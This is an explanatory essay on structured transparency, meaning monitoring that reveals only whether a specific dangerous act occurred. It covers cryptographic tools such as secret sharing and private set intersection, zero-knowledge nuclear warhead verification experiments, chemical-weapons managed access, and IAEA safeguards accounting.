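# Structured transparency: monitoring that reveals only whether a specific dangerous act occurred

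## What structured transparency means and where the idea came from

Structured transparency is the use of rules and technology to control who may learn what from a body of information, when they may learn it, and how they may use it. The usual illustration is a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer without a dog can open a suspicious bag and see everything in it, or leave it shut and learn nothing. An officer with a dog opens only the bags the dog barks at. If the dog never made a mistake, the officer would learn which bags held bombs and nothing else about the people carrying them.

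Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, used the dog to make a second point in a 2018 talk. The owner of the bag can see that the officer used a dog and can hear whether it barked, so the officer cannot easily invent an alert. Digital monitoring does not allow this kind of check unless somebody builds it in, because people cannot otherwise observe a database query.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) traces the aim of structured transparency back to the secret ballot of classical antiquity, which let citizens add their votes to a public total without exposing themselves to intimidation. In a modern monitoring system, the operator, which runs the system and receives its alerts, would get the answer to one agreed question, such as whether a DNA order contains a listed hazard or whether an object under inspection is a genuine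 warhead. A flag list defines the question by setting out the items, patterns or names that make the system raise an alert. A separate auditor checks that the operator uses the system as agreed.

### The worry behind the idea

Much of the recent interest comes from a fear that mass destruction could become easy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argued that punishment would not protect such a society. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would be beyond deterrence, and if each of them destroyed a city, civilisation would not last. Governments would therefore need what he called preventive policing, which means watching citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing such an attack.

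Bostrom described what a full-scale version of this could look like. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and suspicious footage goes to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that monitoring the whole world continuously would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. He called the scheme the "High-tech Panopticon" and deliberately gave it an Orwellian vocabulary.

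Bostrom did not say that anyone should build it. He accepted that even a system held in reserve would raise the risk of tyranny, and he suggested structured transparency as a way to lower that risk. Several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only what her task required. He thought there was perhaps no fundamental barrier to such a design, but he left open how likely anyone was to achieve it. A note to the paper lists what could go wrong. People might subvert the project while building it, or design flaws might surface only after a period of normal use. Even a system that worked as intended could inspire imitations without the same safeguards, and no improvement to the original system would remove that danger.

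Others had started from the same fear and looked for less sweeping surveillance. *Surveil things, not people* (Christiano, 2018) starts from the premise that one person's share of humanity's resources might someday be enough to destroy the world, and proposes monitoring materials and machines instead of people. A DNA supplier does something similar when it checks the sequences in its orders, because it can look for a dangerous product without monitoring its customers' daily lives.

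In 2018, Garfinkel objected that people arguing over surveillance either debate how much privacy to give up for how much security or deny that any trade-off exists, which he found implausible. He wanted more work on techniques that shrink the trade-off. He also described a trade-off between security and accountability. Agencies keep their selection rules secret because suspects could evade published ones, so outsiders can't check whether the rules are fair or accurate. He thought automation could help with both trade-offs, because software can screen data before an analyst sees it, and one program is easier to audit than hundreds of officials. His example of misuse by officials was "LoveInt", jargon within the US National Security Agency for looking up a partner or an ex.

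Trask and colleagues then set out a general framework in 2020 and revised it in 2024. They credit the name "structured transparency" to Eric Drexler, who encouraged the work and commented on early versions.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, took Bostrom's argument seriously but disliked his remedy. He asked whether "provably beneficial surveillance" might be possible, meaning a regime that suppresses catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people enjoy today. By "provable" he meant mathematical proof where it applies and very strong practical safeguards where it does not. He offered no design, but he was optimistic because existing surveillance systems mostly operate with little outside oversight, seldom divide the work among bodies with different motives, and often face no effective competition, so obvious improvements remain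 untried. This is a fair reason to look for a design but not a strong reason to expect success, since the agencies that run such systems may prefer to leave those improvements untried.

Drexler returned to the subject in *Security without Dystopia* (2024), which focuses on specific mechanisms. An operator might be limited to a fixed number of queries, enough to investigate a few cases but not to search a whole population. Filters can block certain kinds of query. Time windows can open recent records for an active threat and keep older ones sealed. Splitting keys among several parties can prevent a sensitive search until all of them agree, and overseers can withdraw permission after an abuse. Drexler grants that complexity, reliability and trust all become harder to manage as such systems grow.

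### Five components and four obstacles

Trask and colleagues say a system has structured transparency to the degree that it enforces standards set in advance about who should know what, when they should know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. The definition takes these standards as given, so someone else has to decide whether they are good. The same tools can enforce bad standards equally well. For example, a firm could train an algorithm on users' online activity in perfectly encrypted form and still use the results to manipulate them. Trask and colleagues recommend asking, "Ideal for whom?"

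Structured transparency divides the technical task into five parts. The first is input privacy, which lets a party process information without being able to read it, as a postal service does when it delivers a sealed envelope.

Output privacy means that the person who receives a result should not be able to work backwards from it to the information that went in. Suppose a firm with ten employees publishes an average salary of $50,000, then publishes $52,000 after an eleventh person joins. The firm has revealed no individual salary, but anyone can subtract the old total payroll of $500,000 from the new total of $572,000 and find that the newcomer earns $72,000. Differential privacy, a technique that adds carefully measured random noise to published figures, puts a strict upper limit on how much a reader can infer this way.

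Privacy alone is not enough, because a recipient who sees very little has little reason to believe what they see. Input verification lets the recipient check that the information comes from a source they trust, as a signature does on a letter. Output verification lets them check how the information was processed. A tax auditor does this when confirming that a company's payments obey the tax code, normally by reading the accounts in full. Trask and colleagues argue that, with the right cryptography, an auditor could run an agreed test for signs of fraud, be sure that it ran correctly, and see only its result.

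The fifth part, flow governance, determines who can change the arrangement. The paper's physical example is a safe-deposit box with several keys, which no single keyholder can open. In a monitoring system, flow governance stops an operator from quietly adding names to the flag list.

In the first version of the paper, Trask and colleagues describe three obstacles to structured transparency. The copy problem is that no technical limit stops people who receive information from passing it on or misusing it. Trask and colleagues do not think anyone can fully solve this problem. The bundling problem is that people often have to reveal other facts to make one fact credible. For example, someone who shows a doorman a driver's licence to prove their age also reveals their name and address, because a date of birth cut out of the card would not be credible. A trusted third party can reduce both problems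 by looking at everything and reporting only the relevant fact. But the third party then knows more than anyone else, and somebody has to oversee it, which is the recursive oversight problem.

The 2024 revision adds a fourth obstacle, the edit problem, which *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) had already described alongside the other three. Whoever stores information can alter it before sending it, and the recipient cannot tell. This matters for monitoring because a government under arms inspection or a customer ordering a pathogen may have a strong motive to falsify data, whereas a hospital sharing data for research usually does not.

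### The cryptographic tools

Five techniques recur in proposals for narrow monitoring, and none requires much mathematics to follow.

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. Two organisations can therefore compare hashes to find out whether they hold the same file without showing it to each other. The protection fails when the data has few possible values. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, for example, so anyone with an ordinary computer can hash them all and use the results to recover the numbers from a hashed list.

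Secret sharing splits a number into pieces that individually reveal nothing about it. For example, the number 42 can be split among three people using remainders after division by 100. Two people receive random shares, say 17 and 88, and the third receives 37. The shares add up to 142, which leaves a remainder of 42. Any two holders together learn nothing about the secret, because the missing share could make the remainder any value from 0 to 99. The holders can also calculate with numbers they cannot see. If they hold shares 61, 5 and 64 of a second secret, 30, each person adds their own two shares and announces the remainder. The results are 78, 93 and 1, which add up to 172 and leave 72, the sum of 42 and 30.

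Secure multiparty computation extends the method from addition to any calculation, but it requires many more messages between the parties. Garfinkel described a 2015 protocol that uses it to detect tax fraud by finding purchases that one company reports but no other company reports as a sale. The tax authority sees the discrepancies but none of the underlying accounts. He believed that the Estonian government had used the protocol.

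A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend insists that they differ. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The friend then says whether he swapped them. A friend who was only guessing would be right half the time in one round, but would get twenty rounds in a row right only about once in a million attempts. After enough correct answers, the man is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Garfinkel cites work by Joshua Kroll (2016) that applies such proofs to official procedures. An agency could prove to the public that it still follows the selection rule the public approved, and that the rule has certain fairness properties, while keeping the details secret.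 This would make it harder for the agency to use the need for secrecy as an excuse for avoiding scrutiny.

Private set intersection is a protocol that lets two or more parties find the entries their lists share and learn nothing about the rest. It is useful in police work, for example.

### The search for a bank robber's phone

Suppose the police believe that one unidentified person robbed three banks in different places. If the robber made calls near each bank, the same phone number will appear in the records of all three nearby cell towers. The traditional method, which Garfinkel notes that police have used, is to collect all the records from the three towers and look for a number that appears in all three sets. The police then hold records on tens of thousands of people, nearly all of whom just happened to be nearby.

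Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum showed in 2014 how to run the same search without that collection. Their protocol gives the police only the numbers that appear in all three sets of records. In Garfinkel's summary, the police receive information on perhaps one or two people instead of tens of thousands.

A textbook version of private set intersection shows why this is possible. Suppose a different company holds each tower's records. The companies agree on a large prime number *p*, and each chooses a secret exponent (*a*, *b* or *c*). The first company takes each phone number *x* on its list, computes *x*<sup>*a*</sup>, keeps the remainder after division by *p*, shuffles the list and passes it on. The second company raises each entry to the power *b* and shuffles again, and the third does the same with *c*. The other two lists go through the same steps, each starting with its own company. Every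 number ends up as *x*<sup>*abc*</sup>, and because the order of multiplication makes no difference, a phone that was near all three banks appears as the same scrambled value on all three lists. The companies pick out these shared values, and each removes its own exponent from them alone. All other numbers stay scrambled, and no company can unscramble them without the other two.

In the terms of Trask and colleagues, this search has strong input privacy, and its flow governance is good as long as one of the three companies refuses to cooperate in anything improper. The simple version still leaks some information, because the companies can see the length of each list and how many entries any two lists share. It also has no input verification, so if a company deletes the robber's number from its list beforehand, the search will run normally and miss the robber. The result still needs detective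 work, because a delivery driver whose route passes all three banks would also match, and a robber who left the phone at home would not.

### Coverage, disclosure and false positives

The phone search examines everyone who made a call near one of the banks, but it exposes very few of them. A monitoring system's coverage is whose activity it examines, and its disclosure is what the operator learns about them. Cryptography mainly reduces disclosure, while Christiano's proposal to watch things instead of people concerns coverage.

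A system can disclose very little even when its coverage is total. Bostrom's panopticon does this, at least on paper, because it automatically blurs intimate body parts, can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and closely monitors the officers. Drexler sketches a gentler domestic system in which AI software inside a secure boundary reads rich sources of information and reports only specific signs of a threat, while human investigators get a limited number of narrow queries. He says that this would reliably preclude mass surveillance. That is true only if surveillance means human officials reading people's records and excludes software reading them, a definition that many people would reject.

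Coverage also matters for a practical reason, because once everyone's data pass through a system, the operator can look for something new just by changing the flag list. Bostrom quotes an example from a 2013 article by Sanchez for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. In the example, every home must have cameras, which the authorities may switch on only with a warrant, and for years they follow the law scrupulously. Almost nothing would be disclosed, but Sanchez objected that such a network would be hard to dismantle and far too useful to whoever came to power next.

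Monitoring everyone also makes errors more harmful. In a country of 100 million people, the offender rate of one in a million that Bostrom used would mean 100 offenders. A test far better than most real ones might catch 99 per cent of them and wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of innocent people.

| | People | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 100 | 99% | 99 |
| Innocent | 99,999,900 | 0.1% | about 100,000 |

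Only about one alert in a thousand points to an offender. The rest are false positives, which far outnumber the correct alerts because the base rate, the frequency of the forbidden act among everything examined, is so low. For half of the alerts to be right, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in a million.

The dog reveals nothing about an innocent traveller only if it stays quiet, and an officer who responds to 100,000 false barks opens 100,000 bags. A second test that was as accurate as the first, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would leave about 98 offenders and 100 innocent people, few enough for investigators to handle. But it is hard to design tests whose mistakes are unrelated. A chemistry teacher whose purchases look suspicious to one program will probably look suspicious to the next. The phone search partly avoids the problem of false alarms because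 few innocent people will have been at all three places at the relevant times, and because it starts from a crime that has already happened.

Any system that its builders describe as narrow raises three questions. How narrow is it in practice, given the people it covers, the false positives it produces and what the operator sees when following one up? Who checks the operator, and could that auditor detect a changed flag list or an unauthorised search? Did the system stay narrow when someone had a reason to widen it? The usual failure on this last point is called function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Cryptographers can do a lot to limit disclosure and can help somewhat with auditing. Function creep depends much more on who has the power to change the rules, and people who study surveillance disagree about whether narrow systems stay narrow.

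## Checking nuclear warheads without learning their design

A country that agrees to give up nuclear warheads has to convince an inspector that the objects it dismantles are real warheads. It has a motive to cheat, because dismantling fakes would let it keep its weapons while its rival disarms. But the facts that would prove a warhead is real, such as the shape and mass of the plutonium inside, are among the country's most closely guarded secrets. The law also limits what this country, which negotiators call the host, may show. Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members to help non-nuclear states acquire nuclear weapons, so an inspector from one of those states must not learn how to build them.

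Arms-control treaties have mostly avoided this problem by counting something else. New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian strategic weapons, relied on checks of missiles and bombers rather than warheads, as Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) explain in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. Those checks work for warheads mounted on missiles but not for a warhead in a storage crate, because the crate could contain anything.

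A warhead inspection covers only the objects that the host has declared. This narrow coverage is also a limitation, because testing a declared warhead cannot reveal another one in an undeclared bunker. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) calls this problem very important but sets it aside.

### Attributes, templates and information barriers

An attribute test checks for properties that both sides agree a warhead should have, such as whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than an agreed mass of it. A template test checks whether the object matches a reference warhead of the same model.

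Both tests require measurements that would give away secrets. The usual remedy is an information barrier, equipment that takes the measurement, compares it with the agreed standard and shows the inspector only a green or red light. If the two sides set a minimum of 2 kilograms of plutonium, a component with 2.1 kilograms and one with 6 would both turn the light green, and the inspector would not learn which was which.

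The same example shows the weakness of attribute tests, because a host that knew the threshold could remove nearly 4 kilograms from the larger component and still pass. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, points out that once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows exactly which diversions will go undetected. A template test is much harder to cheat in this way and can distinguish one warhead model from another, but it needs a reference warhead that the inspector has reason to trust.

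### What the Trilateral Initiative built

The most serious official attempt to use information barriers was the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, worked out how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in secret shapes. *The Trilateral Initiative* is an inside account by Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout.

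The participants first looked for a measurement that could not pick up anything classified. They found none, so they settled on measuring attributes behind an information barrier. A gamma-ray detector would establish that plutonium was present and that it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, which is true of Russian and American weapons material. A neutron counter, combined with the gamma-ray readings, would then show whether the plutonium's mass exceeded an agreed minimum. The negotiators chose not to try to prove that an object was a warhead or had come from one. Shea says such proof would have raised far greater security concerns and required trusted templates.

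American scientists demonstrated a system of this kind to a Russian delegation. They measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the results visible, to show that the instruments worked, and then measured a real weapon component with the barrier switched on. Afterwards the Russians chose one of the two samples, and the Americans measured it again behind the barrier to show that the answer had not changed. They also showed that the system shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier.

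In 2002 the project's working group reported finding "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out such inspections. The finding covered plutonium released from military programmes, which is much easier to inspect than a complete warhead. But no inspections followed. By Shea's account, the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in the project than their predecessors, and the parties closed it down, leaving each state free to make its own agreement with the IAEA. Scientists later finished a prototype of the Trilateral measuring system and demonstrated it in 2009.

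### Why neither side trusts the box

An information barrier has to satisfy both the host and the inspector. The host worries that a hidden memory chip or transmitter could carry the full measurement out of the building, so it will want to examine every component and keep the box under its own control. But if the box has been in the host's hands, the inspector worries that someone may have added a switch that turns the light green whatever is inside the container. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Each makes the other harder, because whoever handles the box last could have altered it.

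The inspector also cannot verify the box by asking to see the raw data, because the box is meant to hide that data. Vavrek and colleagues think it may never be possible to prove satisfactorily that electronics and software contain no hidden functions.

The United Kingdom and Norway tried to solve the problem by designing the equipment together. Hoibraten (2011) describes their project as the first collaboration between a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state on verifying warhead dismantlement. According to the UK-Norway Initiative (2012), research began in 2007 on an information barrier and on ways of admitting visitors to secret sites. Engineers from both countries developed the hardware and software together, so neither side had to accept a finished device from the other. Joint design makes the device easier to trust when it is first built, but it does not show that the device used in an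 inspection years later is still the same one. The partners also accepted that they had left many approaches unexplored.

### A measurement with nothing to hide

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to do without the box. The protocol applies the logic of a zero-knowledge proof to a physical object. The final reading contains no secret, so the inspector can look at it directly.

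The 2012 paper explains the principle with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She secretly puts the same random number of marbles into each of two buckets, then empties one bag into each. If Bob counts the same total in both buckets, the bags held equal numbers, but he cannot tell how many marbles came from a bag and how many were already in the bucket. To check that Alice filled the buckets equally, Bob has her prepare ten pairs of buckets. Before she empties the bags, he counts the marbles in nine pairs of his choice, and they use the tenth pair for the proof.

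For warheads, the marbles are bubbles. The host fires neutrons through an object at an array of small detectors filled with tiny superheated droplets, and a neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons and leave fewer bubbles behind them, so the counts across the array would normally form a picture of the inside. These detectors contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure in 2013:

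1. The inspector selects a reference warhead at random from a deployment site, where a fake is unlikely. The host seals it and the items for inspection in containers.
2. The two sides agree on a target count, which is the number of bubbles a detector would show with nothing in the beam. Suppose it is 5,000.
3. The inspector announces which angles and detector positions to measure.
4. The host, which knows the design, works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead will produce at each position. If the answer at one position is 1,800, the host exposes that detector to neutrons in private until it holds about 3,200 bubbles, and covers it so that nobody can see them.
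5. The host presents the preloaded detectors in pairs. The inspector decides which detector in each pair will measure the reference warhead and which will measure the test item.
6. The host irradiates both objects, and the two sides count the bubbles. If the items match, every detector will show about 5,000.

The count varies around 5,000 because neutrons arrive at random. It follows a Poisson distribution, so its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average, or about 71 bubbles. Suppose the host has removed some dense material from the test item, so that the item lets through enough neutrons for 2,100 bubbles instead of 1,800. The detector then ends at about 5,300, which is 300 too many, or roughly four standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 45,000 readings.

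The inspector cannot work out the 1,800 from the total. If a warhead of another design produced 600 bubbles at the same position, the host would preload 4,400, and the inspector would again see about 5,000. The random scatter would also be the same, provided that the preload has its own natural randomness. If the host preloaded exactly 3,200 bubbles every time, only the 1,800 from the warhead would vary, and the scatter would shrink from 71 to about 42. An inspector with enough readings could square 42 and recover the secret number. With a random preload, the scatter is 71 however the 5,000 divides, so the inspector sees only numbers that she could have generated without measuring the warhead.

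The host could still cheat by preparing a false preload to fit a fake warhead. In the example, it could give one detector only 2,900 bubbles, so that the fake's 2,100 bring the total to the target. But the host does not know which detector the inspector will place behind which object.

| | Detector preloaded with 3,200 | Detector preloaded with 2,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead (adds 1,800) | 5,000 | 4,700 |
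| Fake (adds 2,100) | 5,300 | 5,000 |

If the inspector pairs them as the host hopes, both detectors reach 5,000 and the fake passes. If she pairs them the other way, both miss the target by 300. The host has an even chance of being caught in each round, and a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection in five rounds. A failed test also reveals something about the preloads, so the host can be sure of keeping its secrets only if it is honest.

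The 2013 paper simulates inspections of the British Test Object, a set of nested shells that scientists use to calibrate imaging equipment. The object contains 7.75 kilograms of tungsten, which the simulated cheat replaced with lead of the same shape. With a target of 1,000 bubbles and a test that wrongly failed 5 per cent of genuine items, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to miss fewer than 1 per cent of the fakes. Genuine items that failed would be tested again. The 2014 simulations used a target of 5,000 bubbles and covered a subtler cheat, the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, or about 7 per cent.

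### The experiment with metal cubes

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried the method in a laboratory at Princeton. In place of a warhead, they used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a black cover, with a neutron source on one side and seven bubble detectors on the other. Each exposure lasted about four minutes. They repeated every test ten times and added the results, which gave a target of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

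The team tested a matching object and four fakes. With the matching object, the counts scattered around 1,191 by about as much as chance predicts, so they revealed nothing about the pattern. The detectors clearly exposed the fakes with cubes reversed from left to right, an extra steel cube, or a missing steel cube. The hardest fake to detect had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, because aluminium blocks only slightly fewer neutrons. A genuine item would produce a deviation as large as this fake's by chance about once in 77 tests, and Philippe and colleagues recommend stricter criteria or repeated testing for differences this small.

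Philippe and colleagues also calculated a host's chance of cheating undetected with a larger batch. Suppose the host presents one genuine reference warhead and nine fakes, with nine preloads that match the fakes and one that matches the reference. The inspector assigns the preloads at random, so the reference has a one-in-ten chance of getting the right one. If the test fails to detect a mismatch one time in ten, the host's chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1), or 19 per cent. They think these odds might be enough to deter cheating, and a second independent round would cut the host's chance to below 4 per cent.

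The experiment confirmed the central idea that comparing an object with a matching reference can produce a blank result. It used one neutron energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. Princeton University (2016) listed open questions, including how to confirm that the reference warhead is genuine and whether it is feasible to fire neutrons safely at real weapons in secret facilities.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and found more fundamental difficulties. The protocol proves only that objects are alike. If the reference warhead is fake, every item could match it perfectly and still be an empty container. The inspector therefore needs another reason to trust the reference warhead, and somebody has to guard it between inspections.

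The Sandia team's other main concern was leakage through honest mistakes. If someone places a warhead slightly out of line, each internal edge will show up as too many bubbles on one side and too few on the other. If the neutron source never switches on, the inspector will see the preloads themselves, which together form a negative image of the weapon. Even errors too small to notice in one test could add up to a usable picture over many inspections. Cryptographers can easily repeat a zero-knowledge proof thousands of times, but each warhead measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, and one bad result could do permanent harm.

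Some of these problems look manageable. The Sandia team suggested mixing up the detectors before anyone counts them, so that a deviation would show that something was wrong but not where. Glaser and Goldston proposed that the two sides photograph the covered detectors after the test without developing the film. The host could then examine the detectors in private and stop the process if an accident had exposed a secret. If it released them, the inspector could compare them with the photographs to check that the host had changed nothing. No comparable remedy exists for an untrustworthy reference warhead, and I think the Sandia objection on that point is the more serious one for any template method.

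### A method that reads isotopes

Some materials are also hard to tell apart in neutron images, so a host might substitute a cheaper metal that blocks fast neutrons equally well. In 2016 Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a rival method that identifies individual isotopes. It uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which the nuclei of each isotope absorb and re-emit photons of specific energies.

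The host sends a beam of high-energy photons through the warhead and onto a metal sheet called an encryption foil. Uranium in the warhead absorbs photons at energies specific to uranium, so fewer are left to make the uranium in the foil glow. Shielded detectors record only the glow from the foil. The strength of the glow depends on the amounts of uranium in both the warhead and the foil, and the host keeps the foil's composition secret. The inspector has one measurement and two unknowns, so she cannot work out either amount. But if the reference warhead and the test item produce different readings with the same foil, she knows they differ.

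Vavrek and colleagues carried out the first experiments. To represent a warhead, they used a 3.18-millimetre layer of depleted uranium between two sheets of plastic, which represented the explosives. The fake contained lead instead of uranium, its thickness chosen to match the uranium's mass per unit area to within 1 per cent. They made seven measurements on five objects, including a pair with twice as much metal and a partial fake in which lead replaced only half the uranium. They concluded that the method could separate genuine objects from fakes with high confidence in a realistic measuring time.

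This method catches substituted materials better than the original Princeton design, but it protects secrets less completely. The inspector sees a real spectrum instead of a blank result, so the method is not zero-knowledge, as Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge. The host can add more plates of warhead material, so that even a successful calculation would give only the combined total for the warhead and the plates. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a later neutron experiment that relied on the same kind of protection. The paper's calculations suggest that a filter containing 1 to 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would leave the inspector with an upper limit too loose to be useful.

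### Managed access

Inspectors also have to enter the building, where they might see other secrets. Managed access is a set of negotiated rules that let them in but hide whatever is irrelevant to their task. The best-known version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory.

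The inspected state must let the team in, but it can negotiate how much they see. The convention's verification annex allows it to remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the convention's lists are present, the kind of narrow question that structured transparency requires. It can also offer random selection, in which the inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose. If the state withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

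Random selection usually catches large violations but often misses small ones. Suppose a site has 40 similar bunkers and the inspectors may open ten. If ten bunkers hold illegal shells, the inspectors have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one does, their chance is 25 per cent.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so nobody has seen how a government with something to hide would use its right to shroud and negotiate. The procedure may have deterred violations, or governments may have been unwilling to make such a public accusation.

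The UK–Norway project tested managed access for warheads in a series of exercises. In 2008 Norway played a nuclear-armed state called Torland and received a preparatory visit from a British team representing non-nuclear Luvania. The following year Luvania's inspectors monitored the dismantlement of a mock weapon in Torland, and in 2010 the UK and Norway swapped roles for another preparatory visit. Exercises like these help officials find gaps in their procedures, but the players have no real warheads to conceal and no military advantage to gain by cheating.

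### Where inspection stands in 2026

No treaty has used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge protocol to confirm that a warhead is genuine, so there is no record of whether these methods would stay limited to that question if governments pressed to learn more. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype for tracking declared warheads that uses zero-knowledge proofs to let a country show that its records comply with a treaty without disclosing sensitive operational details. Such a system could check that a declaration is consistent, but someone would still have to check that the physical objects match it.

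Even the older and simpler inspections have stopped. Inspection visits under New START ended in March 2020, when the United States and Russia suspended them because of the pandemic. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that verification was largely dormant from 2023, when Russia stopped allowing inspections and exchanging data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending its limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) describes this as the end of more than 50 years of limits.

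As the treaty expired, American and Russian negotiators agreed that new talks should begin quickly. Washington wanted a broader agreement that included China, but China refused to join while its arsenal was far smaller than those of the other two countries. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Putin, Xi and Trump had agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). That is still far from an agreement to let foreign inspectors measure a warhead.

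## Nuclear safeguards: from counting material to wider access

Unlike warhead verification, the inspection of civilian nuclear material has been routine for decades. The IAEA uses inspections, called safeguards, to check that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn material from reactors, laboratories and fuel plants into bombs. Governments first designed safeguards as a narrow audit, but gave inspectors much wider access after the audit missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

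### An audit of declared material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The standard text, known as INFCIRC/153, is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Under it, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that none of it goes into nuclear explosives.

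The state does most of the counting. It keeps accounts of its nuclear material, reports them to the agency and supplies the design of each plant that handles the material. Inspectors check the accounts at agreed strategic points, where measurements give the most information about material moving through the plant or in storage. They weigh containers, take samples and compare the results with the accounts. Between visits they rely on cameras and seals. If a seal is intact, the inspector does not need to measure the contents again. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

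The design was deliberately narrow because countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, did not want foreign inspectors moving freely through their plants and learning commercial secrets. The agreement therefore requires the agency to request only the information it needs and to protect what it learns, and it allows a state to refuse individual inspectors.

The agreement aims for timely detection of the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium containing at least 20 per cent uranium-235). These are rough estimates of the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. Edwin Lyman, quoted in Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025), describes the quantity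 as roughly the material for one Nagasaki-type bomb.

Some specialists think the values set for significant quantities are far too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut them by a factor of about eight. A significant quantity of plutonium would then be about 1 kilogram, which would make accounting for the material much harder.

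### Material unaccounted for

That task is already difficult in a large plant. Suppose a factory starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. Its books show that 400 kilograms should remain. If the staff measure everything and find 370, the other 30 kilograms are "material unaccounted for", the difference between the recorded and measured amounts. A thief may have taken the plutonium, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may have been slightly wrong.

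If the plant can measure its yearly throughput only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The missing 30 kilograms would be well within the normal error, as would the theft of enough plutonium for several bombs.

Inspectors also have to limit false alarms, since each one could mean accusing a government of building a bomb. Suppose the 80 kilograms is a standard deviation, and the inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years when nothing is taken. They would then raise an alarm only when more than about 130 kilograms appear to be missing. A theft would have to reach about 260 kilograms for them to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. Detecting a loss of 8 kilograms with the same confidence would require measurements accurate to about 0.03 per cent.

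Balancing the accounts every month helps, because 1 per cent of a month's throughput is less than 7 kilograms. But a thief could take a little each month, and a badly calibrated scale would make the same error every time, so the monthly discrepancies could still add up to 80 kilograms over the year. The agency therefore needs cameras and seals as well as accounts.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

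Better accounting of declared material would not have exposed Iraq's enrichment program. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers in Iraq than the standard agreement allowed. They discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium with calutrons, large machines that separate isotopes with magnets, and developing centrifuges, which separate them by spinning.

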